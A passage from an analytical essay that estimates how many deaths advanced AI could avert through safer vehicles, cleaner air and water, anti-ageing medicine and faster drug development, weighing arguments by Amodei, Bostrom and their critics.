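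If driverless vehicles replaced all the world's cars, buses and lorries and cut deaths by 80 per cent among their occupants, pedestrians and cyclists, they would avert about 0.8 million deaths a year. Replacing every vehicle would take decades, because vehicles last a long time and many poor countries import them second-hand. Cheaper devices may arrive sooner. Automatic emergency braking, for example, halves the number of crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, though such crashes are only about a quarter of the total.

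### Polluted air and unsafe water

Deaths from air pollution and unsafe water are attributable deaths, like those from smoking. The rows for noncommunicable diseases and infections already include them, so adding them to any of the four groups would count people twice.

The Health Effects Institute, an American research organisation, uses the Global Burden of Disease estimates to attribute 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution. Fine particles outdoors account for 4.9 million of them, smoke from household fuels for 2.8 million and ozone for about half a million. These figures overlap because some people breathe more than one pollutant. The WHO attributes 1.4 million deaths in 2019 to unsafe water, poor sanitation and lack of handwashing, about a million of them from diarrhoea.

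Engineers have known how to prevent most of this harm for decades. Chlorine kills most germs in water, coal plants can remove sulphur from their smoke, and gas and electric stoves make far less smoke than wood fires. Cleaner air depends on who pays for it and whether governments enforce the rules. In 2015 India ordered its coal plants to install sulphur controls within two years, but the government kept extending the deadline and in 2025 exempted most of the plants. China enforced its rules much more strictly after 2013, and average particle levels fell by about 40 per cent in under a decade.

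About two billion people still cook with wood, charcoal, dung, coal or kerosene, mostly because cleaner fuel costs too much to use every day. Since 2016 India has given tens of millions of poor households a gas connection, but many still burn wood because they can't afford refills. The benefits of a clean stove are also less certain than the totals suggest. In the HAPIN trial, researchers gave free gas stoves and fuel to half of 3,200 pregnant women in Guatemala, India, Peru and Rwanda. These women's exposure to smoke fell by about two thirds, but their babies were not significantly heavier and did not have significantly fewer cases of severe pneumonia. Smoke may cause harm over many years, which an eighteen-month trial could not show, or the models may overestimate the child deaths it causes.

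The case for clean water is stronger. Economists led by Michael Kremer pooled trials of water treatment, mostly with chlorine, and found that it reduced deaths among young children by about a quarter. But families have to add chlorine every day unless they have a treated piped supply. About 2.1 billion people lack safe water at home, and supplying it requires pipes, pumps, reliable electricity and a utility that collects enough money for repairs.

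Cheaper energy would remove several of these obstacles. If electricity cost less than charcoal, a family would save money by switching to an electric cooker, so inspectors would not need to enforce the change. Solar panels have become about 90 per cent cheaper since 2010, and cheaper batteries would let people use that power to cook in the evening. Better filter membranes could make dirty or salty water safe with less pressure, and therefore less energy. People would still have to dig trenches and maintain pipes, although faster economic growth from AI could help to pay for that work.

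Estimates of how many deaths clean energy could avert vary widely. A 2021 study found that ending the burning of fossil fuels would avert about one million deaths a year from outdoor particles, while a 2023 study in the *BMJ* estimated about five million from all outdoor air pollution. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how fast risk rises with exposure. In either case, most of those who benefit would be people with heart, artery and lung disease.

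### How AI could increase deaths from war

Advanced AI could also raise the number of violent deaths. The International Committee of the Red Cross has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because their users may not be able to predict whom they will attack. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that such weapons could instead spare civilians, since a machine does not shoot out of fear or anger. Neither side has much evidence from actual wars.

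The danger of a much larger war matters more for the number of deaths. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, warned in 2018 that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. A government that feared an enemy's AI could find its hidden missiles might fire them before it lost them. They also thought better intelligence gathering could make governments less likely to misread each other. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, a review by an international panel of experts, adds the risk that AI could help people with little training make biological weapons.

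A small increase in the risk of a major war could outweigh all the lives that safer cars save. If AI raised the yearly chance of a war killing 100 million people by one percentage point, expected deaths would rise by a million a year. Nobody can estimate that change well, so the range below leaves it out.

### Injury deaths that new technology could avert

As with infections, the range covers only deaths that existing measures would not prevent. Those measures could prevent 1.5 to 3.5 million injury deaths a year, and how these are divided by cause is a judgement based on the remedies above. The low estimate uses the smaller number of remaining deaths and assumes that technology prevents 40 per cent of those on roads, none from violence and 20 per cent of the rest. The high estimate uses the larger number and assumes that technology prevents 80 per cent of road deaths, 20 per cent of those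 from violence and 40 per cent of the rest.

| Cause | Deaths (millions) | Left by existing measures | Technology averts, low | Technology averts, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road crashes | 1.34 | 0.24–0.84 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Falls | 0.86 | 0.46–0.76 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Suicide | 0.77 | 0.27–0.57 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Homicide and war | 0.59 | 0.14–0.44 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Drowning | 0.29 | 0.04–0.14 | under 0.05 | 0.05 |
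| Others | 1.02 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| **Total** | **4.87** | **1.4–3.4** | **0.3** | **1.6** |

The 80 per cent for roads is close to Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, and the 40 per cent for falls matches the reduction in hip fractures from bone drugs. The figures for suicide depend on better treatment of mental illness, and those for violence on better emergency care. On these assumptions, new technology could avert roughly 0.3 to 1.6 million injury deaths a year, or 0.5 to 2.7 per cent of all deaths. If governments fail to enforce speed limits and helmet laws, driverless vehicles could also save many of the people those laws would have saved.

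## Deaths from ageing

New technology could avert roughly 2 to 7 million deaths a year from infections, injuries, smoking, obesity and high blood pressure beyond those existing medicine could avert, which is at most about 12 per cent of the world's sixty million. Whether advanced AI could avert most deaths therefore depends on the largest group, the 26 million people a year who die of noncommunicable disease at 70 or over. WHO's *Preventing noncommunicable diseases* gives older figures of 41 million noncommunicable deaths, 17 million of them before 70, which leaves 24 million at 70 or over.

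Medicine can reduce these deaths by treating each disease, or by slowing the ageing that raises the risk of all of them. For a man of 82 with narrowed arteries, failing kidneys and early dementia, a better heart drug would lower the risk from his arteries but do little for his brain. A treatment that returned his whole body to its condition at 72 would lower all three risks.

Treating diseases one at a time has worked moderately well. Among people aged 70 to 89, the worldwide death rate from noncommunicable disease fell by 23 per cent between 1992 and 2017, from 51 to 39 per 1,000, or about 1 per cent a year, according to *Correlation between noncommunicable disease mortality in people aged 30–69 years*. But *Global, regional, and national burden of diseases and injuries* reports that among people aged 70 and over, death rates from dementia rose by 29 per cent between 1990 and 2019 and those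 from chronic kidney disease by 32 per cent. Some of that rise may come from better diagnosis, and some from people surviving heart disease long enough to die of other diseases.

### What slowing ageing would mean

Biologists don't agree on what ageing is, and the answer affects which treatments could work. On one view, it is damage that builds up in cells and tissues, which medicine would have to repair piece by piece. Mikhail Blagosklonny, a cancer researcher, argued instead that ageing happens because the body's growth programmes keep running after they have done their job. In that case, a drug that turns them down should delay many diseases at once. David Sinclair, a Harvard geneticist, thinks ageing is mainly a loss of epigenetic information, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. If he is right, resetting the marks could make an old cell work like a young one.

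All three views have some support from animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* recounts that silencing a single gene in the insulin pathway nearly doubles a worm's lifespan. Clearing out senescent cells, which have stopped working and release inflammatory signals, lengthens the lives of mice. So does feeding them 20 or 30 per cent less. William Mair, who studies ageing at Harvard, explains the effect of eating less in *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024). When food is scarce, an animal that puts less energy into growth and reproduction, and more into maintaining its body, can outlive the famine and breed later.

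A treatment that only slowed ageing would do little for someone who is already 85, while one that reversed it could help them straight away.

### Drugs that lengthen the lives of mice

Rapamycin, a drug that doctors give to transplant patients, blocks mTOR, a protein that makes cells grow when nutrients are plentiful. The best evidence that it extends lifespan comes from the Interventions Testing Program, an American government program in which three laboratories give the same compound to genetically varied mice. Most compounds tested have not extended lifespan, including resveratrol and, on its own, the diabetes drug metformin. The table gives some of the successes, plus a 2025 result from a German team that combined rapamycin with the cancer drug trametinib.

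| Treatment | Gain in median lifespan, males | Gain, females |
|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin, high dose | 23% | 26% |
| Acarbose (a diabetes drug) | 22% | 5% |
| Canagliflozin (a diabetes drug) | 14% | none |
| Rapamycin and acarbose | 34% | 28% |
| Rapamycin and trametinib | 27% | 35% |

These mice started treatment when young or middle-aged. In the programme's first rapamycin study, published in 2009, mice started at 600 days old, roughly equivalent to a 60-year-old person. The age by which 90 per cent had died rose by 9 per cent in males and 14 per cent in females.

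Rapamycin slows tumours, and most laboratory mice die of cancer, so the drug may lengthen their lives partly by treating that one disease. Cancer causes under a fifth of human deaths. A 2013 German study reported that many of the drug's apparent anti-ageing effects also appeared in mice too young to have aged. Findings in mice may also not carry over to primates. In two long American studies of monkeys on restricted diets, the dieting monkeys outlived their controls in only one.

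### Trials in people

No trial of an anti-ageing drug has been large or long enough to test whether it lengthens human life. The completed trials measured outcomes that appear sooner than death.

| Trial | People | Length | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everolimus, a relative of rapamycin (2014) | 218 aged 65 and over | 6 weeks | Response to flu vaccine | About 20% stronger |
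| RTB101, which also acts on mTOR (2019) | About 1,000 aged 65 and over | 16 weeks | Respiratory illness | No benefit |
| UBX0101, meant to clear senescent cells (2020) | 183 with arthritic knees | 12 weeks | Knee pain | No benefit |
| Rapamycin, the PEARL trial (2025) | 114 aged 50 to 85 | 48 weeks | Fat around the organs | No clear change |

The best-known proposal is TAME, a trial that would give metformin or a placebo to 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for about six years. It would count the first of several events to occur in each person, including heart attack, stroke, cancer, dementia and death. Researchers proposed it in 2015, but ten years later it had not enrolled anyone, partly because metformin is off patent and no company would profit if the trial succeeded.

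Companies usually develop a new drug for a single disease first. Retro Biosciences, a start-up whose stated aim is to add ten healthy years to human life, is testing a drug meant to restore lysosomes, the compartments where cells break down waste. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the company is expanding its safety trial from 76 to 108 healthy volunteers and then plans to treat people with Alzheimer's disease.

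### Partial reprogramming in the human eye

Shinya Yamanaka shared the 2012 Nobel Prize for discovering that switching on four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. A fully reprogrammed cell loses its function, and mice whose cells were reprogrammed too far developed tumours. Partial reprogramming uses some of the genes for a limited time, so that a nerve cell, for example, becomes younger in some respects but remains a nerve cell.

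In a 2024 experiment by an American company, 124-week-old mice that received three of the genes lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with about 9 for untreated mice. The treatment roughly doubled their remaining lifespan but lengthened their total lifespan by only about 7 per cent.

The first human trial began in 2026. Its sponsor, Life Biosciences (2026), which Sinclair co-founded, is treating patients with glaucoma or a related condition, both of which damage the nerve cells connecting the eye to the brain. A virus carries the three genes into the eye, and the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline for eight weeks to switch them on. If something goes wrong, stopping the antibiotic switches them off.

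In October Life Biosciences reported on its first three patients, all with glaucoma. None had a serious side effect in 56 days, and the trial's safety board agreed to triple the dose for the next group. In two of the patients, at least 28 per cent of the points in a standard test of the visual field improved by more than four decibels. But the trial had no control group, and glaucoma patients' scores on this test vary a good deal and often improve with practice. According to Newsbeast (2026), James Tsai, a New York glaucoma specialist who had no part in the trial, suggested that the treatment might have strengthened signals from surviving cells without regenerating tissue.

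The trial can't show that the technique would prevent deaths. The company's chief scientific officer says the company is not attempting whole-body rejuvenation for now, and the longevity researcher Matt Kaeberlein considers the eye a sensible place to start because side effects there are less likely to be fatal (both quoted in Ledford, 2026, *World-first*). A treatment for the whole body would have to reach the heart, brain and kidneys without causing cancer in tissues whose cells divide constantly.

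### The dispute over limits

In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky, who studies longevity at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC), argued that life expectancy would not rise far beyond about 85. *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the 21st Century*, which he and his colleagues published in 2024, examined the eight countries with the longest-lived people, as well as Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. According to UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of six and a half years over that period, and the gains were shrinking. The average rise was about 2.2 years a decade, less than the three that the researchers counted as radical extension. They concluded that such extension is implausible this century unless medicine can slow ageing, and that no more than about 15 per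 cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100.

In a CNN interview that KVIA carried, Olshansky argued that progress against major diseases will have a diminishing effect, because medicine has already prevented most early deaths and people now live long enough for ageing to become their main risk.

The demographer James Vaupel took the rival view in his 2004 article *In Methuselah's Mould*. He predicted that life expectancy would keep rising by 2.5 years a decade, as it had since 1840, or perhaps a little faster. On that trend, the life expectancy of Japanese women, then 85, should have reached 90 by 2024, but it reached about 87.

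But some regions have kept gaining even as the average slowed. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* followed 450 regions of western Europe from 1992 to 2019. The slowdown came mostly in regions that were already behind and among people aged 55 to 74. In the leading regions, men kept gaining about two and a half months of life expectancy a year, and women about one and a half. The risk of dying between 75 and 84 fell by about 1.5 per cent a year throughout. This is good evidence that Europeans have not yet reached a ceiling on life expectancy, though at the leading regions' pace women would need about eighty years to gain another ten.

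Other critics object to predicting the future from past death rates. Mair accepts that medicine did not slow ageing between 1990 and 2019, but points out that nobody was trying to. He says old data can't show whether the limit would hold against treatments for ageing. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argues that animals have no fixed limit either, since drugs such as rapamycin extend their maximum lifespan. Olshansky largely agrees with them about what would be needed. He calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research on ageing. His co-author Bradley Willcox told JABSOM (2024), the University of Hawaii's medical school, that treating ageing early might add decades of healthy life, but that results would take years, perhaps decades, to appear.

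The dispute is therefore mostly about whether anyone will learn to slow ageing soon. De Grey (2004) argued in *Escape Velocity* that a modest success would lead to much larger ones. If a first treatment gives a 60-year-old an extra twenty years, she may live to receive a better one, and so on without limit. This requires treatments to add at least a year to people's remaining lives every year. Even in the leading European regions, life expectancy at birth has been rising by only one and a half to two and a half months a year.

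### Everyone at a 20-year-old's risk

Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would succeed completely, with rejuvenation medicine holding everyone at the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. He puts that rate at 0.05 to 0.08 per cent a year. The result below uses 0.07 per cent, near the middle of that range.

1. There are about 8.2 billion people, and 0.07 per cent of them is 5.7 million.
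2. About 60 million people die each year now, so medicine would avert about 54 million deaths, or nine tenths of the headline figure.
3. At a constant risk of 0.07 per cent, people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007), and half would still be alive after 990.

Bostrom calculates that launching superintelligence immediately would raise the life expectancy of people now alive unless the risk of it killing everyone were above 97 per cent. That threshold depends almost entirely on the assumption that ageing would be treated. In another case he considers, ageing remains untreated and people gain only 20 years on top of the 40 they can now expect. The same formula then gives a threshold of 33 per cent (1 − 40/60).

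The figure of 54 million is right only if the treatments reverse ageing in people who are already old, since slowing it would leave an 85-year-old with an 85-year-old's risk of death. The treatments would also have to reach the whole world and work in every vital organ, because someone with a young heart can still die of dementia. They would then have to keep working for centuries, in bodies older than any that doctors have seen, without some new cause of death appearing.

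Even then, treating ageing alone would not be enough. Injuries kill 4.87 million people a year, which is most of the 5.7 million deaths the calculation allows. Newborn deaths and deaths from malaria and all other infections would have to nearly disappear, unless injury deaths also fell substantially. Bostrom regards his assumption as conservative because superintelligence could also reduce deaths from infections, accidents and suicide, but for the world as a whole, the assumption already includes most of that reduction.

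Medicine would not have to stop ageing to avert most deaths among the old. Just over half a billion people are 70 or over, and about 30 million of them die each year. If medicine kept their risk of dying at that of a 60-year-old in a rich country, roughly 1 per cent a year, about five million would die each year.

### Why proof takes so long

A drug that slows ageing makes little difference to the risk of death at first. If it slows ageing by 10 per cent, a person who takes it for five years ends up biologically half a year younger than someone who doesn't, and is on average a quarter of a year younger over that period. If the risk of death doubles every eight years, the drug lowers the person's average risk over those five years by only about 2 per cent.

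A standard formula gives the number of deaths a trial must record to have a good chance of detecting an effect:

deaths needed ≈ 31 / (ln r)²

Here r is the death rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. A trial needs about 630 deaths to detect the effect of a heart drug that cuts deaths by a fifth (r = 0.8). If 16 per cent of the people in a five-year trial die, as might happen among people in their seventies, that takes about 4,000 participants. For the drug that slows ageing by 10 per cent, r is 0.979, so the trial would need some 67,000 deaths and more than 400,000 participants. A trial of a drug that slows ageing by 25 per cent would still need nearly 70,000 participants. Either trial could be much smaller if it ran for fifteen or twenty years, because the benefit grows with time.

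Researchers hope to avoid long trials by using ageing clocks, statistical models that estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA or proteins in the blood. If a drug reliably turned back a clock, a trial could take months. Regulators have not accepted any clock as a substitute for survival, and different clocks can disagree. In the CALERIE trial, which asked about 220 healthy adults to eat a quarter less for two years, one clock showed ageing slowing by 2 to 3 per cent and two others showed no change.

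A clock may also respond to something other than ageing. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) reports that six protein-based clocks gave younger readings in a trial of a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Treating sick lungs could by itself make a patient's blood look younger, so the result does not show that the drug slows ageing.

Drug developers have relied on misleading markers before. Torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by more than two thirds, but in a trial of 15,000 people that Pfizer stopped in 2006, 93 people on the drug died, compared with 59 on placebo. Doctors trust blood pressure because more than a hundred trials have shown that drugs that lower it also prevent strokes and deaths. Ageing clocks would need similar trials that measure deaths before anyone could rely on them.

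### Three cases for the largest group

Existing medicine would prevent between 1 and 12 million of the 26 million deaths if it were fully delivered, leaving 14 to 25 million. The number of remaining deaths that new medicine could avert depends on how much it can affect ageing.

If advanced AI can only treat diseases, the estimate is that the remaining deaths would fall by 20 to 36 per cent, the same range used for heart and artery disease before 70. The worldwide fall of 23 per cent over 25 years is within that range.

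The second case adds a drug that slows ageing by 10 to 25 per cent, roughly the gains from rapamycin in mice. If the risk of death doubles every eight years, the drug's effect depends heavily on how long people have taken it.

| Years on the drug | Fall in risk of death, ageing 10% slower | Fall in risk of death, ageing 25% slower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 8% | 19% |
| 30 | 23% | 48% |

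The estimate for this case uses the thirty-year figures and assumes that the benefits of the two kinds of drug multiply. In the third case, everyone has a 20-year-old's risk of dying.

| Case | Share of remaining deaths averted | Deaths averted a year (millions) | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better disease treatment only | 20–36% | 3–9 | 5–15% |
| The same, plus modest slowing of ageing | 38–67% | 5–17 | 9–28% |
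| Full control of ageing | nearly all | 14–25 | 23–42% |

Only the first case continues what medicine has already done in people. The second relies on mouse results that nobody has reproduced in humans, and in the drug's first year it would avert hardly more deaths than the first case. Nobody has achieved the third in any mammal. It would also avert most deaths from noncommunicable disease before 70, many deaths from pneumonia and some from falls, so anyone who uses it has to raise the estimates for those other groups.

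## What advanced AI could add to medical research and to delivery

Most of the vaccines, drugs and ageing treatments that could avert these deaths do not exist yet. Scientists would find some of them without advanced AI, though probably later. AI's contribution is the time it saves, so estimating it requires guessing how fast medicine would have moved without AI.

### Medicine without advanced AI

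Baseline progress is the fall in death rates that would happen without advanced AI. By Naghavi and colleagues' figures, the world's age-standardised death rate fell by about 1.6 per cent a year between 2000 and 2023. At that pace it would be 15 per cent lower after ten years, 55 per cent lower after fifty and nearly 80 per cent lower after a hundred. The fall since 2000 came partly from new discoveries and partly from higher incomes, less smoking and wider use of old drugs.

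Drug research has also become less productive. In 2012 Jack Scannell and his colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved in America per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. The decline levelled off around 2010. If it resumed, baseline progress would slow and AI would have more to add.

### From idea to approved drug

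A new drug typically takes about sixteen years to go from the choice of a target, usually a protein that seems to matter in the disease, to approval. The table combines two sets of industry averages. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published the figures for the laboratory stages in 2010. Those for human trials and review come from BIO, an American trade group, and cover 2011 to 2020.

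| Stage | Years | Share that succeed | What AI can shorten | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 51% | Choosing and designing molecules | Making and testing the best ones |
| Animal and other safety tests | 1 | 69% | Predicting which molecules are toxic | Months of dosing animals |
| Phase 1: safety, in a few dozen people | 2.3 | 52% | Planning, choice of dose | Watching for side effects |
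| Phase 2: first test of benefit, often in a few hundred patients | 3.6 | 29% | Finding eligible patients | Waiting for the disease to change |
| Phase 3: large comparison with placebo or existing treatment | 3.3 | 58% | Finding patients, cleaning data | Recruitment, a year or more of follow-up |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 | 91% | Preparing and checking documents | Inspections, official decisions |
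| **Total** | **about 16** | **about 3%** | | |

Greater intelligence would not shorten some of the waiting in drug development. Before regulators approve a drug that people will take for years, they generally expect its maker to have given it to animals for six to nine months. They also want about a year of data showing that it stays stable in storage. Factories have to produce consistent batches, and patients have to agree to take part in trials.

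If AI cut the 4.5 years of molecule design to nothing, a drug would still take 11.5 years. Raising the success rate would help more. If AI doubled the share of drugs that pass phase 2, the same number entering human trials would produce twice as many approved medicines. Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano, who work on computational drug discovery, likewise argued in 2021 that fewer clinical failures would be worth more than faster or cheaper discovery. About half of the failures in later trials happen because the drug doesn't work well enough, often because it acts on the wrong target.

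### Why the covid vaccines were fast

The covid vaccines are the fastest known case of vaccine development. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received it in March, phase 3 trials began in July, and American regulators authorised it for emergency use on 18 December. Design took less than 1 per cent of those eleven months, so designing the vaccine faster would have saved almost no time.

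Moderna could work that quickly because scientists had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003. By 2017 they knew how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that provokes useful antibodies. Companies also overlapped steps they normally take in sequence, regulators read the data as they arrived, and the American government committed more than ten billion dollars, much of it to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked.

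The covid vaccine trials went faster because the disease was spreading so quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people and had counted 170 cases of covid within four months, 162 of them in the placebo group. The trial of the tuberculosis vaccine M72/AS01E took three years to record 39 cases. Governments could pay to overlap the steps of development and build factories early for any disease, but a heart drug will never be tested while the disease it treats is spreading that fast.

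### Amodei's case for a compressed century

The best-known argument that AI will speed medicine up enormously is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He predicts that powerful AI would give us the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He assumes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which goes beyond matching human experts. He also has a commercial interest in the prediction.

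Amodei thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often several each, which suggests skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, a large group of very able researchers could pursue many at once. He guesses that AI acting as a biologist, designing and directing experiments as well as analysing data, would make them at least ten times as often.

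He also lists limits that intelligence alone can't overcome: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. In biology the first three matter most, and human constraints matter later, in clinical trials. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing laboratory tests to replace animal experiments. But he is very sceptical that anyone could get a century of progress in one year, because some experiments must follow others.

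Amodei argues that most clinical trials are slow because most drugs barely work. The standard formula for trial size supports this. A trial has to record only about 65 deaths to detect a drug that halves them, a tenth as many as for a drug that cuts them by a fifth. With the same participants, the trial of the stronger drug could finish in about eight months instead of five years. Amodei thinks a drug could go from start to finish in about a year, and that regulators could arguably have approved the covid vaccines in two months. Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart and needed another two weeks to take full effect, so two months would have left no time for an ordinary trial of whether they worked.

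His forecasts for this compressed century include reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infections, a 95 per cent fall in cancer deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a doubling of the human lifespan to 150. To support the cancer forecast, he notes that death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that pace they would fall by 64 per cent in fifty years, 87 per cent in a hundred and 95 per cent in almost 150. The lifespan forecast requires treatments for ageing, for which there is no trend in the past century to extrapolate.

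### Objections from biology, drug development and economics

Laboratory biology is slow too. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty replies to Amodei that AI may lack the data it needs, because many of the obstacles are physical. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Even in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, hundreds of genes have unknown functions, and scientists often can't predict whether a plant gene will work there without trying it. McCarty also repeats a story from the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory had an experiment ruined by a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket. Finding the cause took six months, and a robot doing the same work would have had to notice the oily film.

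Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who has written about the drug industry for more than twenty years, has also long argued that AI mostly speeds up steps that were not holding drugs back, while drugs keep failing in patients for reasons that nobody has the data to predict. Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated in 2016 that a small improvement in how well laboratory models predict results in patients can be worth more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. Their result supports Lowe's argument, but it also shows where advanced AI could do the most good, if it could build better models of disease.

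The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that economic growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. If AI makes everything in medical research except human trials fast and nearly free, trials will take up most of the time and money still needed.

Bostrom, who favours reaching superintelligence fairly soon, doubts that AI systems just short of it would lower death rates quickly, because many new treatments have to pass long trials and then need more time to reach people around the world. Yet his main model assumes that everyone's risk of death drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as superintelligence is launched successfully. Adding a ten-year wait for the treatments would lower the highest acceptable risk of extinction in the model only from 97 to 96 per cent. At the average risk of death he assumes,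 one in forty a year, 78 per cent of people would survive the wait and then gain more than a thousand years each. The wait would matter far more if the treatments added only twenty years.

Some fierce opponents of rushing to build advanced AI accept its medical promise. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent but grants that the prospects for radical life extension "look excellent" if humans build a superintelligence that shares their aims. He objects to the risk and to imposing it on people without their consent.

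### How AI-designed drugs have done in patients

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is one of the most advanced drugs designed by generative AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. The company used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for formal safety tests, compared with the usual four and a half years.

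*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common on the drug as on placebo, though liver problems and diarrhoea led some patients to stop. On average, the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The uncertainty intervals overlap, and a rough calculation from them puts the true difference anywhere between zero and about 240 millilitres.

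Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose of a phase 3 trial in September. The trial will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks and measure how fast they lose lung capacity, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well, which would be in 2029 or 2030. Insilico had its candidate in early 2021, after eighteen months of discovery, so testing and review would have taken eight or nine years.

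Researchers led by Madura Jayatunga of the Boston Consulting Group counted how many AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in clinical trials up to 2023. Of the 24 that had finished phase 1, 21 (88 per cent) succeeded, compared with an industry average of 52 per cent. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, compared with an average of 29 per cent, but with so few molecules the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. So AI seems to help chemists make molecules that people can tolerate. It is still unclear whether it helps them choose better targets, which matters more.

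Later results are mixed. In 2025 the company Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug it had found with machine learning for a disease of the brain's blood vessels, after longer follow-up showed no lasting benefit. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists found with physics simulations and some machine learning, succeeded in two phase 3 trials the same year. Psoriasis rarely kills, and the drug blocks a protein scientists already knew was a good target.

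AI may also contribute to the basic biology that comes before a drug target is identified. In September 2026 Anthropic said its AI model, Claude, had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the case is weak evidence that AI can make such discoveries by itself. The discovery would also be a long way from a medicine.

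### Growth and robots as a cure for poverty

Delivering existing medicine to everyone would avert roughly 15 to 35 million deaths a year, far more than new tools against infections and injuries could. Some optimists therefore expect AI to close the delivery gap as well, by making poor countries richer and using robots to build the roads, clinics and water pipes they lack.

Amodei is more cautious about what AI can do for poor countries than about what it can do for biology, since economies involve many human constraints and poverty sustains corruption. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, partly because some inventions, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine, would be easier to deliver. His "dream scenario" is 20 per cent economic growth a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions and half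 from the spread of new technology. East Asia's fastest-growing economies reached about 10 per cent.

If sub-Saharan Africa's economy grew by 20 per cent a year for ten years and its population stayed the same, its income per head would rise from about $2,000 to $12,000, close to China's today. Pritchett and Summers estimated that a 1 per cent rise in income lowers child death rates by 0.2 to 0.4 per cent in the long run. By that estimate, a sixfold rise would cut child death rates by about 30 to 50 per cent. That would save many children but leave much of the delivery gap open.

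Money also has to reach the health system. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa per head after companies found oil offshore in the 1990s, yet more than 70 of every 1,000 children there still die before the age of five. In Bangladesh, which is much poorer, the rate is less than half that. *Health Without Wealth* argues that health gains in poor countries now come more from targeted medicine and aid than from general development. That makes growth less necessary for saving lives, but the essay also warns that health gains used to come with better government and health systems, and now bring less prosperity.

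Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead argue that donors would do more good by funding research and advocacy for economic growth than by funding programmes that have worked in randomised trials. If they are right, a technology that raised growth everywhere could improve health more than any single vaccine, even if it acted slowly.

AI might not raise growth much. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.7 per cent in total over ten years. He was considering systems that do a modest share of office tasks, so his estimate is little guide to the effect of AI that can do most research. Automation could also hurt countries whose main advantage is cheap labour, which Amodei lists as an unsolved problem.

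Robots already help deliver medical supplies in Rwanda, where drones carry blood to rural hospitals. A 2022 study found that the drones arrived more than an hour sooner than cars would have and that 67 per cent less blood expired. The drones worked because the government paid for them and trained staff were waiting at the hospitals. Robots that could also build and repair clinics would lower costs much further, but someone would still have to buy them and protect the building sites from militias.

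### How much progress a delay would cost

Pass-through is the number of years of medical progress lost for each year's delay to advanced AI. Suppose ordinary science would cure a disease in 2060, and AI that arrives in 2030 makes research ten times as fast. The remaining thirty years of work take three, and the cure comes in 2033. If the AI arrives in 2031, the last 29 years of work take 2.9, and the cure comes 0.9 years later than it would have. If AI makes progress k times as fast, then

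pass-through = 1 − 1/k

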